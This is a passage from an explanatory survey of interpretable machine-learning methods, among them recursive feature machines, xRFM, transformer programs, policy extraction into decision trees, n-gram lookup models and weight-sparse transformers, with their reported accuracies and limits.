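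*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves a more discouraging result. In its setting, the relevant directions' share of the AGOP's total weight shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, even when the gradients are averaged over unlimited fresh inputs. The two results may be compatible. If one relevant direction has a weight of 10 and 10,000 irrelevant ones have a weight of 1 each, the relevant one has only about 0.1 percent of the total but still has ten times the weight of any other direction.

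*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the linear version of the method, M stays close in every round to what it would be with infinite data. The error is on the order of √(d/n) for d inputs and n examples, so quadrupling the data halves it. The theorem assumes random inputs with no preferred direction and an answer that depends on only a few combinations of them. No comparable result covers every round of the nonlinear version on real data.

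### Do networks learn the same matrix?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues got the idea from trained networks. If W is a layer's table of weights, then WᵀW describes which directions of its input the layer amplifies. They proposed that training makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's input. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting smiles, the first layer's WᵀW and AGOP had a correlation of at least 0.97. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular data sets, the median correlations were above 0.85. RFMs also learned nearly the same main direction as a network's first layer, with a correlation above 0.99 on 12 face tasks.

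In one case, the matrix showed that a network was using the wrong evidence. The network detected lipstick with 91 percent accuracy, but its matrix highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by 4 points when the researchers gave everyone in the test photographs the same lips, and by 27 points when they gave everyone the same eyes.

The correlations are impressive, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues could prove their proposal only in special cases, such as training on a single example or training one layer at a time under simplifying assumptions. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a different formula that has to hold. It covers networks trained with weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² to the average loss. Once training has converged, small changes to W no longer affect the total, so the pull of the penalty and the pull of the data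 cancel out. Writing this as an equation and multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ ∇ℓᵢ hᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ∇ℓᵢ lists how fast the loss on that example changes with hᵢ. Unlike the AGOP, this formula uses the loss and the layer's inputs as well as gradients.

They then built a case in which the AGOP fails. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 examples are at (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the target changes only with x₁ and x₂, so the AGOP puts almost all its weight on those two inputs. But the network also has to fit the rare examples elsewhere, where the x₃x₄ term is 50 times larger, so most of its weights end up on x₃ and x₄. When the researchers trained such a network, WᵀW had a similarity below 0.07 with the AGOP and 0.994 with the theorem's formula.

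This case is artificial, and the theorem also has limits. Its formula correlates weakly with the weights for most of training, and the correlation rises sharply only near the end. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also found that their formula and the AGOP have a similar algebraic structure for a common type of kernel, which helps to explain why the AGOP usually works. In an RFM, their formula had an average accuracy of 85.2 percent on 120 data sets, compared with 85.1 percent for the AGOP and 83.7 percent for the same kernel without feature learning. So the AGOP seems to be a good approximation to what networks learn in ordinary cases, though not in all cases.

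The dispute matters to anyone who uses RFMs to draw conclusions about networks, but much less to anyone who uses them in place of networks. M is part of the RFM's own computation, so reading M shows what the RFM relies on, whether or not any network has learned the same thing.

### xRFM and the 2026 leaderboards

On the 121 data sets, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 85.4 percent for RFMs, 83.8 percent for the same kernel without feature learning, 82.0 percent for random forests and 79.4 percent for fully connected neural networks. The RFMs took 40 minutes to run, and the networks took five hours. But an RFM requires computing the similarity between every pair of training examples, and it learns only one matrix for the whole table, even if different inputs matter for different people.

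Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, addressed both problems with a tree:

1. Take a sample of the data, run one round of an RFM on it, and find the direction with the most weight in the AGOP.
2. Calculate each example's position along that direction and split the data at the median, which gives two equal halves.
3. Split each half in the same way until no group, or leaf, has more than about 60,000 examples.
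4. Train a separate RFM in each leaf. A new example goes down the tree to one leaf, and only that leaf's RFM makes the prediction.

In an artificial test, the answer depended on inputs 1, 3 and 5 when input 0 was positive and on inputs 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. xRFM split the data on input 0 and found the three relevant inputs on each side. A single RFM would have marked all seven inputs as relevant without separating the two cases. Beaglehole and colleagues also let the model use only the diagonal of M, which suits tables because each column usually has its own meaning.

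On the TALENT benchmark, they compared xRFM with 31 other methods, including boosted trees, tuned neural networks and TabPFN-v2, a foundation model from early 2025. xRFM was the most accurate method on the 100 regression data sets and ranked third on the 200 classification data sets. These tables had at most 100,000 training examples, so the tree would have split any of them at most once, and xRFM's accuracy on them probably comes mostly from the improved RFMs in the leaves. The tree matters more on bigger tables. On 17 data sets with 70,000 to 500,000 examples, xRFM came first on regression and second on classification, though that comparison didn't include a foundation model.

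xRFM looks much weaker in 2026. Based on the TabArena ratings that Codesota copied in June, it should beat LightGBM on about 38 percent of data sets and TabPFN-3 on about 13 percent. It does worse on TabArena than on TALENT partly because 38 of TabArena's 51 data sets are classification tasks. On a smaller version of TabArena in 2025, it was still among the top three methods for regression.

xRFM is unlikely to still be competitive on regression. On TabArena's 13 regression data sets, *TabFM* reports a rating of 2055 for its own model and 1867 for TabPFN-3, so its lead over that model extends to regression. In the October ranking in *Thinking in Depth*, foundation models took the first eight places, ahead of every method that, like xRFM, learns from one table at a time. The capability gap between feature-learning kernels and neural networks on tables grew from close to zero in mid-2025 to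 substantial within a year.

### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix faithfully lists the inputs that matter to an RFM. In a model of Californian house prices, the largest number on the diagonal was for longitude. In a breast cancer model, it was for the average number of concave points on the cell nuclei in a biopsy image, which doctors also consider a sign of malignancy. In a model of taxi tips, the pickup location was important in one leaf but less so in another.

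But the diagonal holds squared rates of change, so it omits their signs. It can show that longitude matters to house prices but not that houses in the west cost more. Beaglehole and colleagues inferred the direction from their knowledge of California's coast. This would be a serious weakness in a hospital. If an RFM learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients, its matrix would show only that asthma matters, and doctors would expect that and see nothing wrong. An additive model's graph would show the direction of the effect.

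The rest of the matrix contains some information about the direction of effects. If two inputs have opposite signs in the main direction, raising one and lowering the other push the prediction the same way. But the matrix doesn't show which way, because a gradient and its opposite contribute the same numbers to M. It also averages over all the examples in a leaf, so it can't describe a risk that falls until middle age and then rises.

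Knowing M doesn't make individual predictions readable either, because each prediction in a full leaf is still a sum over 60,000 training examples. The tree is also harder to read than an ordinary decision tree, because a split can depend on a weighted sum of many columns instead of one column, such as age or income. Beaglehole and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare the AGOP with other measures of input importance.

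### Foundation models that average past cases

Another approach makes the sum over training cases easier to read and gives up on reading the features. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, started with TabICL, a foundation model for tables. TabICL's transformer turns each row into a list of 512 numbers, and an ordinary network then turns the new row's list into a prediction. They replaced that last network with the formula

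ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = K(h(x), h(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ K(h(x), h(xⱼ)).

Here h(x) is the transformer's list of numbers for a row, after one more learned transformation, and yᵢ is the outcome of past case i. They also changed how TabICL processes past cases so that identical rows always get identical lists, then retrained the model on artificial tables.

The weights wᵢ can't be negative and add up to 1, so they can't cancel each other as the terms in kernel regression can. If past patients who died have 30 percent of the weight, the predicted risk of death is 30 percent, and a doctor can look up the patients with the largest weights.

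On 55 classification data sets, this model averaged 82.9 percent accuracy with a Gaussian kernel, compared with 83.1 percent for a single TabICL model and 83.3 percent for an ensemble. The differences were not statistically significant. But TabICL dates from 2025 and belongs to an older generation of foundation models, so the hospital would still have to consider how much less accurate this model is than the newest ones.

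The weight was also spread over many cases. Miftachov and colleagues measured this with perplexity, exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ), which equals 5 if five cases share the weight equally. The average perplexity was 29 percent of the training set size, or about 2,900 cases in a table of 10,000, which is too many for anyone to check. When they used only the five nearest cases, which a doctor could go through in a few minutes, accuracy fell by about 1.6 points to 81.3 percent.

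This makes the final step readable, but the transformer still determines which patients count as similar. On a diabetes data set, the five neighbours it selected were closer to the new patient in glucose and body mass index than ordinary nearest neighbours were. Accuracy was 75.3 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the ordinary method. This suggests that the transformer's measure of similarity is sensible, although the test covered only 154 people. A doctor who disagreed with the choice of neighbours could not find out why the transformer selected them. The prototype networks for birds have the same problem.

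### Modular arithmetic and corrupted data

Small arithmetic puzzles are a good test of feature learning because the right features aren't visible in the raw inputs. In addition modulo 61, sums wrap around after 60 as hours do on a clock, so 40 + 30 gives 9. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained an RFM on half of the 3,721 possible pairs of numbers, giving every number its own input so that nothing in the data showed that 40 comes after 39. The RFM eventually reached 100 percent accuracy on the other half. As often happens with networks, it became accurate on new pairs only well after it had fitted the training pairs, a delay called *grokking*.

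The learned matrix was made up of blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. This matches the structure of the task, since adding 1 to a number shifts every answer by one. The details of the pattern seem to matter little, because two versions of the RFM learned different matrices from the same training pairs and both solved the task.

*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025), a master's thesis, found that this success depends on clean data. When 32 percent of the training answers were wrong, a neural network still did well on held-out pairs, but the RFM's accuracy was 68 percentage points lower. The RFM also lost accuracy when some pairs appeared repeatedly in the training data and others were missing. It did worse than the network in six of seven tests that left out a whole category of pairs, such as those containing an odd number.

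Pasternak then tested which part of the RFM was failing. He gave a plain kernel machine the first-layer features of a network trained on data with 16 percent wrong answers. The kernel machine's accuracy was close to perfect at every level of noise, and higher than that of the network that had supplied the features. So the kernel could work well despite wrong answers, but the AGOP wasn't producing good features from noisy data. Giving the kernel random features with the right shifted pattern also helped a lot.

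His remedy is to multiply the training answers by the inverse of the kernel matrix before each fit, so that the different possible answers share information. He also averages M over several rounds to keep it stable. When the data contained wrong answers, this closed 64 percent of the gap to the network on average. In another test, he wrote each number as its remainders after division by three smaller numbers. With divisors of 3, 5 and 7, for example, 40 becomes 1, 0 and 5. The modified RFM beat the network in five of six comparisons of this kind, though the network did badly on many of these tasks.

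These results raise concerns about real tables, which nearly always contain errors, but Pasternak tested only arithmetic. He also reported each model's highest test accuracy at any point in training, which overstates the accuracy of all of them, and he adjusted the strength of his transformation to suit the task.

### Resistance to deliberate attacks

Neural networks are notoriously vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested kernel machines and networks against such changes on five image data sets and three tabular ones. On unaltered images, the kernel machines were usually as accurate as the networks or slightly less accurate. Their accuracy fell more slowly as the permitted changes grew, and in some cases it was up to 40 percentage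 points higher than that of networks with ordinary training.

The advantage depended on how the researchers fitted the kernel machine. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, with each pixel's brightness changed by up to 40 levels out of 255, a kernel machine trained with a logistic loss classified 73.4 percent correctly. A small convolutional network trained on adversarial examples classified 28.0 percent correctly. Kernel regression, the method used inside an RFM, managed only 12.5 percent with the same Gaussian kernel.

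RFMs were nearly as robust as the kernels they started from, and feature learning sometimes made them much more accurate. On photographs of house numbers, it added 20 percentage points to a Gaussian kernel's accuracy. But more rounds of feature learning tended to make an RFM easier to attack. This may be because stretching distances along the important directions makes predictions change faster there, so a small change to the input can alter the prediction more.

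Most of the evidence comes from simple images of clothing, digits and characters. On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network was more robust than the kernel machines against one of the two main types of attack. Yadav and colleagues note that these attacks were designed for networks and may miss weaknesses specific to kernels, though they think this is unlikely. The study offers no proof that kernel machines are more robust, even though their formulas are much simpler than those of networks.

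### Language models

Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped in 2022 that the AGOP could replace the usual way of training networks and reduce the cost of large language models. Nobody appears to have built a language model from RFMs since. Cheng and colleagues applied the linear version to text, but only to illustrate the features it learns.

xRFM's tree would remove one of the obstacles, the size of the kernel matrix. With a trillion words or word fragments, 24 rounds of splitting would produce about 17 million leaves of just under 60,000 each, and the matrix for one leaf would take up about 14 gigabytes. The trouble is that the leaves share nothing except the splits above them. Each one would have to learn grammar and facts from 60,000 fragments, about as much text as a short novel. RFMs also learn only one reweighting of the raw inputs, comparable to the first layer of a network, while a transformer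 builds new features on top of old ones through many layers.

Researchers have applied the method to existing language models. Pasternak and Boix-Adsera et al. both cite work by Beaglehole et al. that combines predictors across several layers of a language model to detect concepts and steer the model's behaviour. This may be useful for monitoring, but the network still produces all the text, so the RFM helps oversee an opaque model rather than replacing it.

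## Programs trained or extracted in place of networks

Programs are easier to understand than kernel machines, because engineers already know how to read, test and debug them. Some researchers constrain a network during training so that they can print it as code. Others train an ordinary network and extract a program or a decision tree from it. Still others predict text by looking up what followed the same words in a large collection of text. These models are analyzable because people can read their computation, and a computer can sometimes check the smaller ones on every possible input. They have matched networks on simple controllers and puzzles but not on language, and many of the programs are too long for anyone to understand as a whole.

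### A transformer that prints out as Python

In an ordinary transformer, every component adds its result to the same list of numbers, so the results overlap and are hard to separate. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, prevented this with three constraints:

- Each position in the text has a set of named variables, such as the symbol at that position and the position's number. Each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Every component writes its result to a new variable, so nothing gets mixed.
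- Each attention head follows a rule that pairs every value of one variable with exactly one value of another. For example, a head might look for the nearest position where the symbol is a 4, and copy a variable from there. Some heads count the matches instead of copying.
- Each block of neurons reads two variables and writes one, so a lookup table can replace it. If each variable has 8 possible values, the table has 64 entries.

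At the end, a classifier adds up learned weights for all the variables and picks the answer with the highest total.

Gradient descent makes only gradual changes, so it can't switch a head from one variable to another in one step. Training therefore starts with each head reading a mixture of variables, such as 60 percent of one and 40 percent of another, and slowly sharpens each mixture into a single choice. The finished model can be converted into a Python program that produces exactly the same outputs.

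The simplest example is a puzzle in which letters and numbers alternate. The model has to recall which number followed the last letter when it appeared before, so the answer to "a1b2b2a" is 1. A model with two attention heads got every test example right. Its program amounts to this:

```
def predict(tokens):
    letter = tokens[-1]
    for j in range(len(tokens) - 2, 0, -1):
        if tokens[j - 1] == letter:
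            return tokens[j]
    return "unknown"
```

One head finds the symbol just before each position, and the other uses that to find the nearest place where the letter came before.

The printed program is longer because the model learned "look one place back" as a list of cases. Position 2 looks at position 1, position 3 looks at position 2, and so on. The one wrong case, in which position 9 looks at position 0, does no harm because position 9 always holds a letter and the program only uses what came before each number. But the list ends at position 9, the last position in the training examples, whereas the short version above works at any length.

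### Accuracy against ordinary transformers

Friedman and colleagues trained programs for seven small tasks, most with inputs of at most 8 symbols. On five tasks, including sorting and reversing a list, the programs got more than 99 percent of the output symbols right. The worst result was 75.7 percent, for ranking symbols by how often they appear. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks, and the gap grew with problem size. When the researchers raised both the maximum input length and the number of different symbols from 8 to 16, the programs' accuracy was more than 50 percentage points below the transformers' in the hardest case.

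The main problem seems to be that training doesn't find good programs that exist. A person can write a program of this kind that reverses a list of any length using only two attention heads. At length 16, programs trained from a random start were about 24 percent accurate. When the researchers set the attention heads and the lookup table's inputs by hand and trained only the rest, accuracy was 99.9 percent in two runs and 80.8 percent in a third.

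The programs did better on simple text classification. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each method classified correctly.

| Task | Word counts only | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Objective or subjective sentence | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

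These near-ties are limited evidence that the programs can match ordinary transformers. A method that ignores word order did about as well on three of the four tasks, so those tasks hardly test what transformers are good at. The ordinary transformers were also small, and though they started from ready-made word vectors, they had none of the pretraining on large amounts of text that makes language models capable.

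### What 2,000 lines of code reveal

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new programs in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and measured how many whole answers were correct, as well as how many individual symbols. A list with one wrong symbol is not sorted, but it can still get a high score when symbols are counted individually.

| Task | Symbols correct | Whole answers correct |
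|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Adding numbers of one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Changes to the training examples, model size and length of training eventually raised accuracy on addition to 76.3 percent, which is still poor for sums like 47 + 85. Much of the lost accuracy came from forcing the model to make single choices instead of using mixtures. At one point during training, the version with mixtures got 90.5 percent of whole answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2 percent.

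Being able to read the code did help with one bug. A program that counts how often each symbol appears had a perfect score on its test examples, but a checking tool found that it failed on an input of seven 4s, answering "six" every time. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but could not output "seven", because no training example had needed that answer. Only 6 of the 335,922 possible inputs consist of seven identical symbols, so a random sample could easily miss them all. After the researchers added examples with high counts and retrained the model five times, all five versions were correct on every possible input.

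The longer programs were much harder to understand. One program for ranking symbols had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to a component that correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, the classifier's totals for second place were 15.9 for 3 and 15.8 for 4. The count subtracted 8.6 from the total for 3 but only 1.4 from the total for 4, so 4 won. This explains how the program made the mistake, but nobody can say why the weights have those values. The researchers could explain individual errors this way but did not work out the program's overall method.

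Even short tasks produced long programs. One of the original programs for reversing a list of up to 8 symbols had 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic pruning.

### Decision trees that imitate game-playing networks

An alternative to constraining a network is to train it normally and then distil it into a simpler model that replaces it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that does this for controllers, which choose an action at every moment.

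Recording a network's games and fitting a tree to its moves doesn't work well. A small mistake by the tree can lead to a situation that the network never got into, so the tree has no example to follow. VIPER therefore repeats the following steps:

1. Let the current tree play, and record the situations it gets into.
2. Look up what the network would have done in each situation, and add these examples to the data.
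3. Draw a new sample from the data in which important situations appear more often, and fit a new tree to it.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. The importance of a situation s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the network plays on from there, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if action a comes first. In the video game Pong, suppose the worst move costs 0.1 points on average when the ball is far away and a whole point when it is about to pass the paddle. VIPER then samples the second situation ten times as often. This weighting made the trees much smaller. A perfect player of Atari Pong needed 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with an older method that treated all situations alike.

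| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated two-legged robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible, so the ties can't show whether the network would do better on a harder task. On the running task, the tree scored 4 percent lower than the network and was more than ten times the size of any of the other trees. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted in this way perform badly when no tree can approximate the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that the trees are also not the smallest possible.

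The Pong tree also had an easier input than the network. It received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, while the network worked from screen pixels. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that recent readable controllers for video games often get such numbers from another neural network. In that case, people can read how the controller responds to the ball's position but not how the system found the ball.

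A tree with 769 nodes has 385 end points. A person can explain a single move by following one path through the tree, which takes a few minutes at most. But nobody could keep all 385 paths in mind and predict how the tree will play. The same paper therefore classes VIPER's large trees as explainable but not interpretable in Lipton's strictest sense.

These trees are still simple enough for a computer to check easily. The tree for simplified Pong had a perfect average score over 50 games, but a checking tool found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one node at the top of the tree, and the tool then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

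### Short programs from small networks

A decision tree has no loops or memory, so it's a poor way to write down a procedure such as long addition. MIPS, a method from Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracts programs that have both. It starts with a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS looks for the smallest such network that does a task perfectly, and then turns it into code:

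1. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds weights that are nearly whole numbers.
2. It collects the hidden states from many examples. On simple tasks these form tight clusters, and MIPS tries to label each cluster with whole numbers or with bits (zeros and ones).
3. It lists how the labels change with each input, and searches for a short formula that produces the same changes.

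In the network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. MIPS labelled each cluster with two bits, the output digit and the carry. The program it extracted is the carrying method taught in schools. It takes three bits, the two input digits and the current carry. The next output digit is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

The rewriting step is important for readability. For the task of adding up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced a short, exact Python program with or without this step. Without the rewriting, the program was full of unexplained constants, and one line calculated b − c − d − e + x + 480, so a reader could not tell what it did. With it, the program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

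MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The networks had solved all 62, because the researchers excluded any task that a network couldn't learn perfectly. So extraction failed on almost half of the tasks, even though they were very simple. In some cases the network's states were too noisy to label correctly. In others the network used a continuous quantity, for example to track which of two numbers had appeared more often, and such quantities don't form clusters.

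### Programs written by language models

A language model can also be asked to write the program from examples. Michaud and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. They gave it an example of the input and output lists and allowed three attempts at each task. It solved 30 of the 62 tasks, including 11 that MIPS failed on, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed on. Language models have become far better at programming since January 2024, so current ones would probably solve many more than 30.

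An auditor can read and test a program written by a language model without knowing anything about the model's weights, because the model plays no part in the program's decisions once it is running. But the code doesn't show where its rules came from. Suppose a language model writes a lending program that rejects applicants whose debts exceed 43 percent of their income. The auditor can see the threshold, but not whether the model calculated it from the lender's data, reproduced it from a web page or made it up. Names and comments can also mislead, since a variable called "repayment_risk" may measure something else. If the program calls a neural network, for example to read scanned documents, that part remains opaque.

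### A wind-farm controller with seven terms

The examples so far are games and puzzles. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) tried to replace a network in a job with money at stake, controlling a wind farm's output. A wind farm sells its power a day ahead, based on a forecast. If it produces more or less than it sold, it pays or receives a price for the difference, which the grid operator sets after each 15-minute period. The farm can reduce its output when the grid has too much power, but it must decide before it knows the price.

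The researchers trained a neural network to make these decisions, then fitted explainable boosting machines, the additive models made of curves and heat maps, to its actions. They used measurements from a Belgian offshore wind farm and tested the controllers in a simulation of the last six months of 2023. The costs are per megawatt of the farm's capacity for each 15-minute period.

| Controller | Average cost | Reduction |
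|---|---|---|
| None | €3.22 | |
| Simple price thresholds, common in industry | €1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree with three levels | €0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, 5 curves and 10 heat maps | €0.36 | 89% |
| Additive model, 1 curve and 6 heat maps | €0.58 | 82% |
| Neural network | €0.21 | 93% |

Most of the difference between the network and the smallest additive model arose because the researchers deliberately dropped or replaced effects that an expert couldn't defend to the grid operator. For example, the larger model tended to increase output if the farm had already produced more than it sold. That makes sense if the farm is continuing a plan, but if the surplus came from a bad forecast, the farm would be adding to it whether or not the grid needed the power. For this farm, which has a capacity of 370 megawatts, the smallest model costs about €137 more than the network every 15 minutes.

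The smallest model explained only 57 percent of the variation in the network's actions. It still achieved most of the savings, partly because the training gave more weight to actions that earned more money, much as VIPER gives more weight to important situations. The model is a much better controller than the price thresholds, though it would be unreliable as an explanation of the network.

The controller's price curve shows that it cuts output most sharply when the estimated price is between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour, and less sharply at lower prices. This looked like a mistake, so Bruninx and colleagues checked the data and found that the final price was more likely to stay negative when the estimate was in that range than when it was lower. They suspect that at lower prices many other producers react at once and overshoot. The controller has not yet run on a real wind farm.

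### Predicting text by looking it up

Programs for lists and wind farms do much narrower tasks than a language model, which has to predict the next word of any text. Before neural networks, language models usually made this prediction by counting. A 5-gram model finds every place where the last four tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) appear in a collection of text and counts what came next. Longer contexts would improve the predictions, but a table of all the longer phrases would be too large to build.

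Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on length. Their model finds the longest ending of the prompt that appears anywhere in the collection, and uses the counts of what followed it:

P(next token) = (times the ending appears followed by that token) / (times the ending appears).

Suppose the prompt is "As my dentist likes to say, to be or not to be, that is the". A 5-gram model uses only the comma and "that is the", which many different words could follow. The longer lookup drops the opening phrase about the dentist, which appears nowhere in the collection, and finds the rest of the quotation. If the quotation appears 1,000 times and "question" follows it 950 times, the lookup gives "question" a probability of 95 percent.

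To do this quickly, the system stores a list of every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, and the system finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches. A collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 41 halvings. Its index fills 10 terabytes of disk, and counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

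With a collection of 360 billion tokens, the lookup correctly predicted 47 percent of the tokens in new documents, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. When it could match at least 15 tokens of the prompt, it was right more than 75 percent of the time. The researchers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, so the lookup couldn't just copy the answers.

The lookup still falls so far short of neural language models that the usual measure, average loss, can't be used to compare them. If the true next token never followed the matched phrase in the collection, the lookup gives it a probability of zero, and one such case makes the average loss infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore reported perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better) only for mixtures of the lookup and a neural model. Adding the lookup reduced the perplexity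 of Llama-2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, from 4.59 to 3.96. The 13-billion-parameter version with the lookup reached 4.41, better than the larger model alone. So the counts contain information the networks had missed. But when the mixture wrote text, the lookup sometimes produced completely irrelevant words that led the text off topic, and the researchers concluded that it wasn't ready to replace neural models.

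The lookup's weakness is that it needs exact matches. Given "to floss or not to floss, that is the", it probably finds no match longer than the last few words, so it has to guess the next word from those alone. A person or a good neural model would still predict "question".

Searching the prompt as well as the collection would help the method handle names and phrases that are new but repeated. The two-head program for letters and numbers already searches its prompt, and researchers have found the same mechanism in large language models, where they call it an induction head. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that such heads can also avoid giving zero probability to symbols that haven't yet appeared in a given context. Suppose "b" has appeared three times in a prompt, followed by 2 each time, and there are four possible numbers. Plain counting gives the other three numbers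 a probability of zero. Adding one imaginary appearance of each number gives 2 a probability of 4/7 and the others 1/7 each. The paper shows that a transformer can do the equivalent by directing part of its attention to a marker at the start of the text. Its proofs cover artificial sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few, so they explain part of how transformers predict text but don't provide a readable model that could replace one.

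The lookup lets anyone see which documents a prediction came from. Barez and colleagues describe a tool called OLMoTrace that uses the same index to find passages in a neural model's output that appear word for word in the model's training text. This can reveal copying, but a match doesn't prove that the model got the phrase from that document, and the network still writes the text.

### Where simplified models and networks part ways

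A tree or program extracted from a network usually agrees with the network on the data used for the extraction. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether this agreement holds on new kinds of data in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the part of each network that finds the matching open bracket, for example by reducing its lists of 32 numbers to a few dimensions.

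On bracket patterns like those in training, four dimensions were enough for the simplified version to nearly match the original network's predictions. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost details that the network needed for unfamiliar patterns. Another simplification made each position attend to only one other position. It matched the network on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on brackets nested deeper than 10, so someone studying it would have overestimated the network's accuracy on those brackets.

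They found a similar problem in larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, repeating a name from earlier in the code, simplifying a single attention head (apparently an induction head) reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and as little as 61 percent on other languages. The experiments covered only small networks and changed one component at a time. Simplifying a whole network at once might cause larger differences.

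This is a serious problem for surrogates, because people want an explanation of a network mostly to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested, where the simplified version is least reliable. An auditor who approved a bank's network after reading a decision tree that imitates it could be wrong about the unusual applicants who matter most.

A tree that replaces the bank's network can't give a different decision from the one the bank uses, but that decision may still be bad. Distillation can make bad decisions more likely, because the tree may lose whatever helped the network cope with new cases. The tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in 50 test games but could still lose from a starting position that the original network handled. A bank would therefore have to test the tree directly on new and unusual cases, rather than rely on how well it matched the network on old ones.

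## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Transformers that can be converted into Python programs lose a lot of accuracy on harder tasks, and researchers have extracted exact programs only from networks that do very simple tasks. A milder constraint is to train an ordinary transformer with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights were not zero. For a few simple tasks, researchers have traced a model's choice from input to output through a handful of weights, but nobody has read a whole model this way. Training and running one of these models also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary transformer of the same ability.

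### Keeping only the largest weights

A neuron in an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer connects to thousands of others, which makes superposition easy. Gao and colleagues expected that a neuron with only a few dozen connections would have to be more selective. Their models have nearly the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and most have eight layers. Their running total holds 2,048 numbers at each position in the text, each in its own *channel*. Training repeats two steps:

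1. Adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error in predicting the next token, as in ordinary training.
2. In every table of weights, keep the largest ones, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

If a table held only the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.2, and the model could keep half of them, it would keep 0.9 and −1.2. Training still adjusts the other two at the next step, and they return if that makes them large enough. The share of weights kept starts at 100 percent and usually falls to its target over the first half of training.

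The researchers also let only about a quarter of the neurons and other units be active at once. The one part of the model they left dense is a table that scores each possible next token based on the previous token. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

The training text was Python code written by two of OpenAI's larger language models. It included 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more varied code. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple code would let interesting circuits appear in small models.

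### Isolating the part that does a task

They then wrote 20 tasks, each giving the model some Python code and two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to continue a loop with "in" if it began with "for" and with a colon if it began with "while". In a third, the correct token depends on whether a variable defined earlier is a set or a string, because Python adds to a set with ".add" and to a string with "+=".

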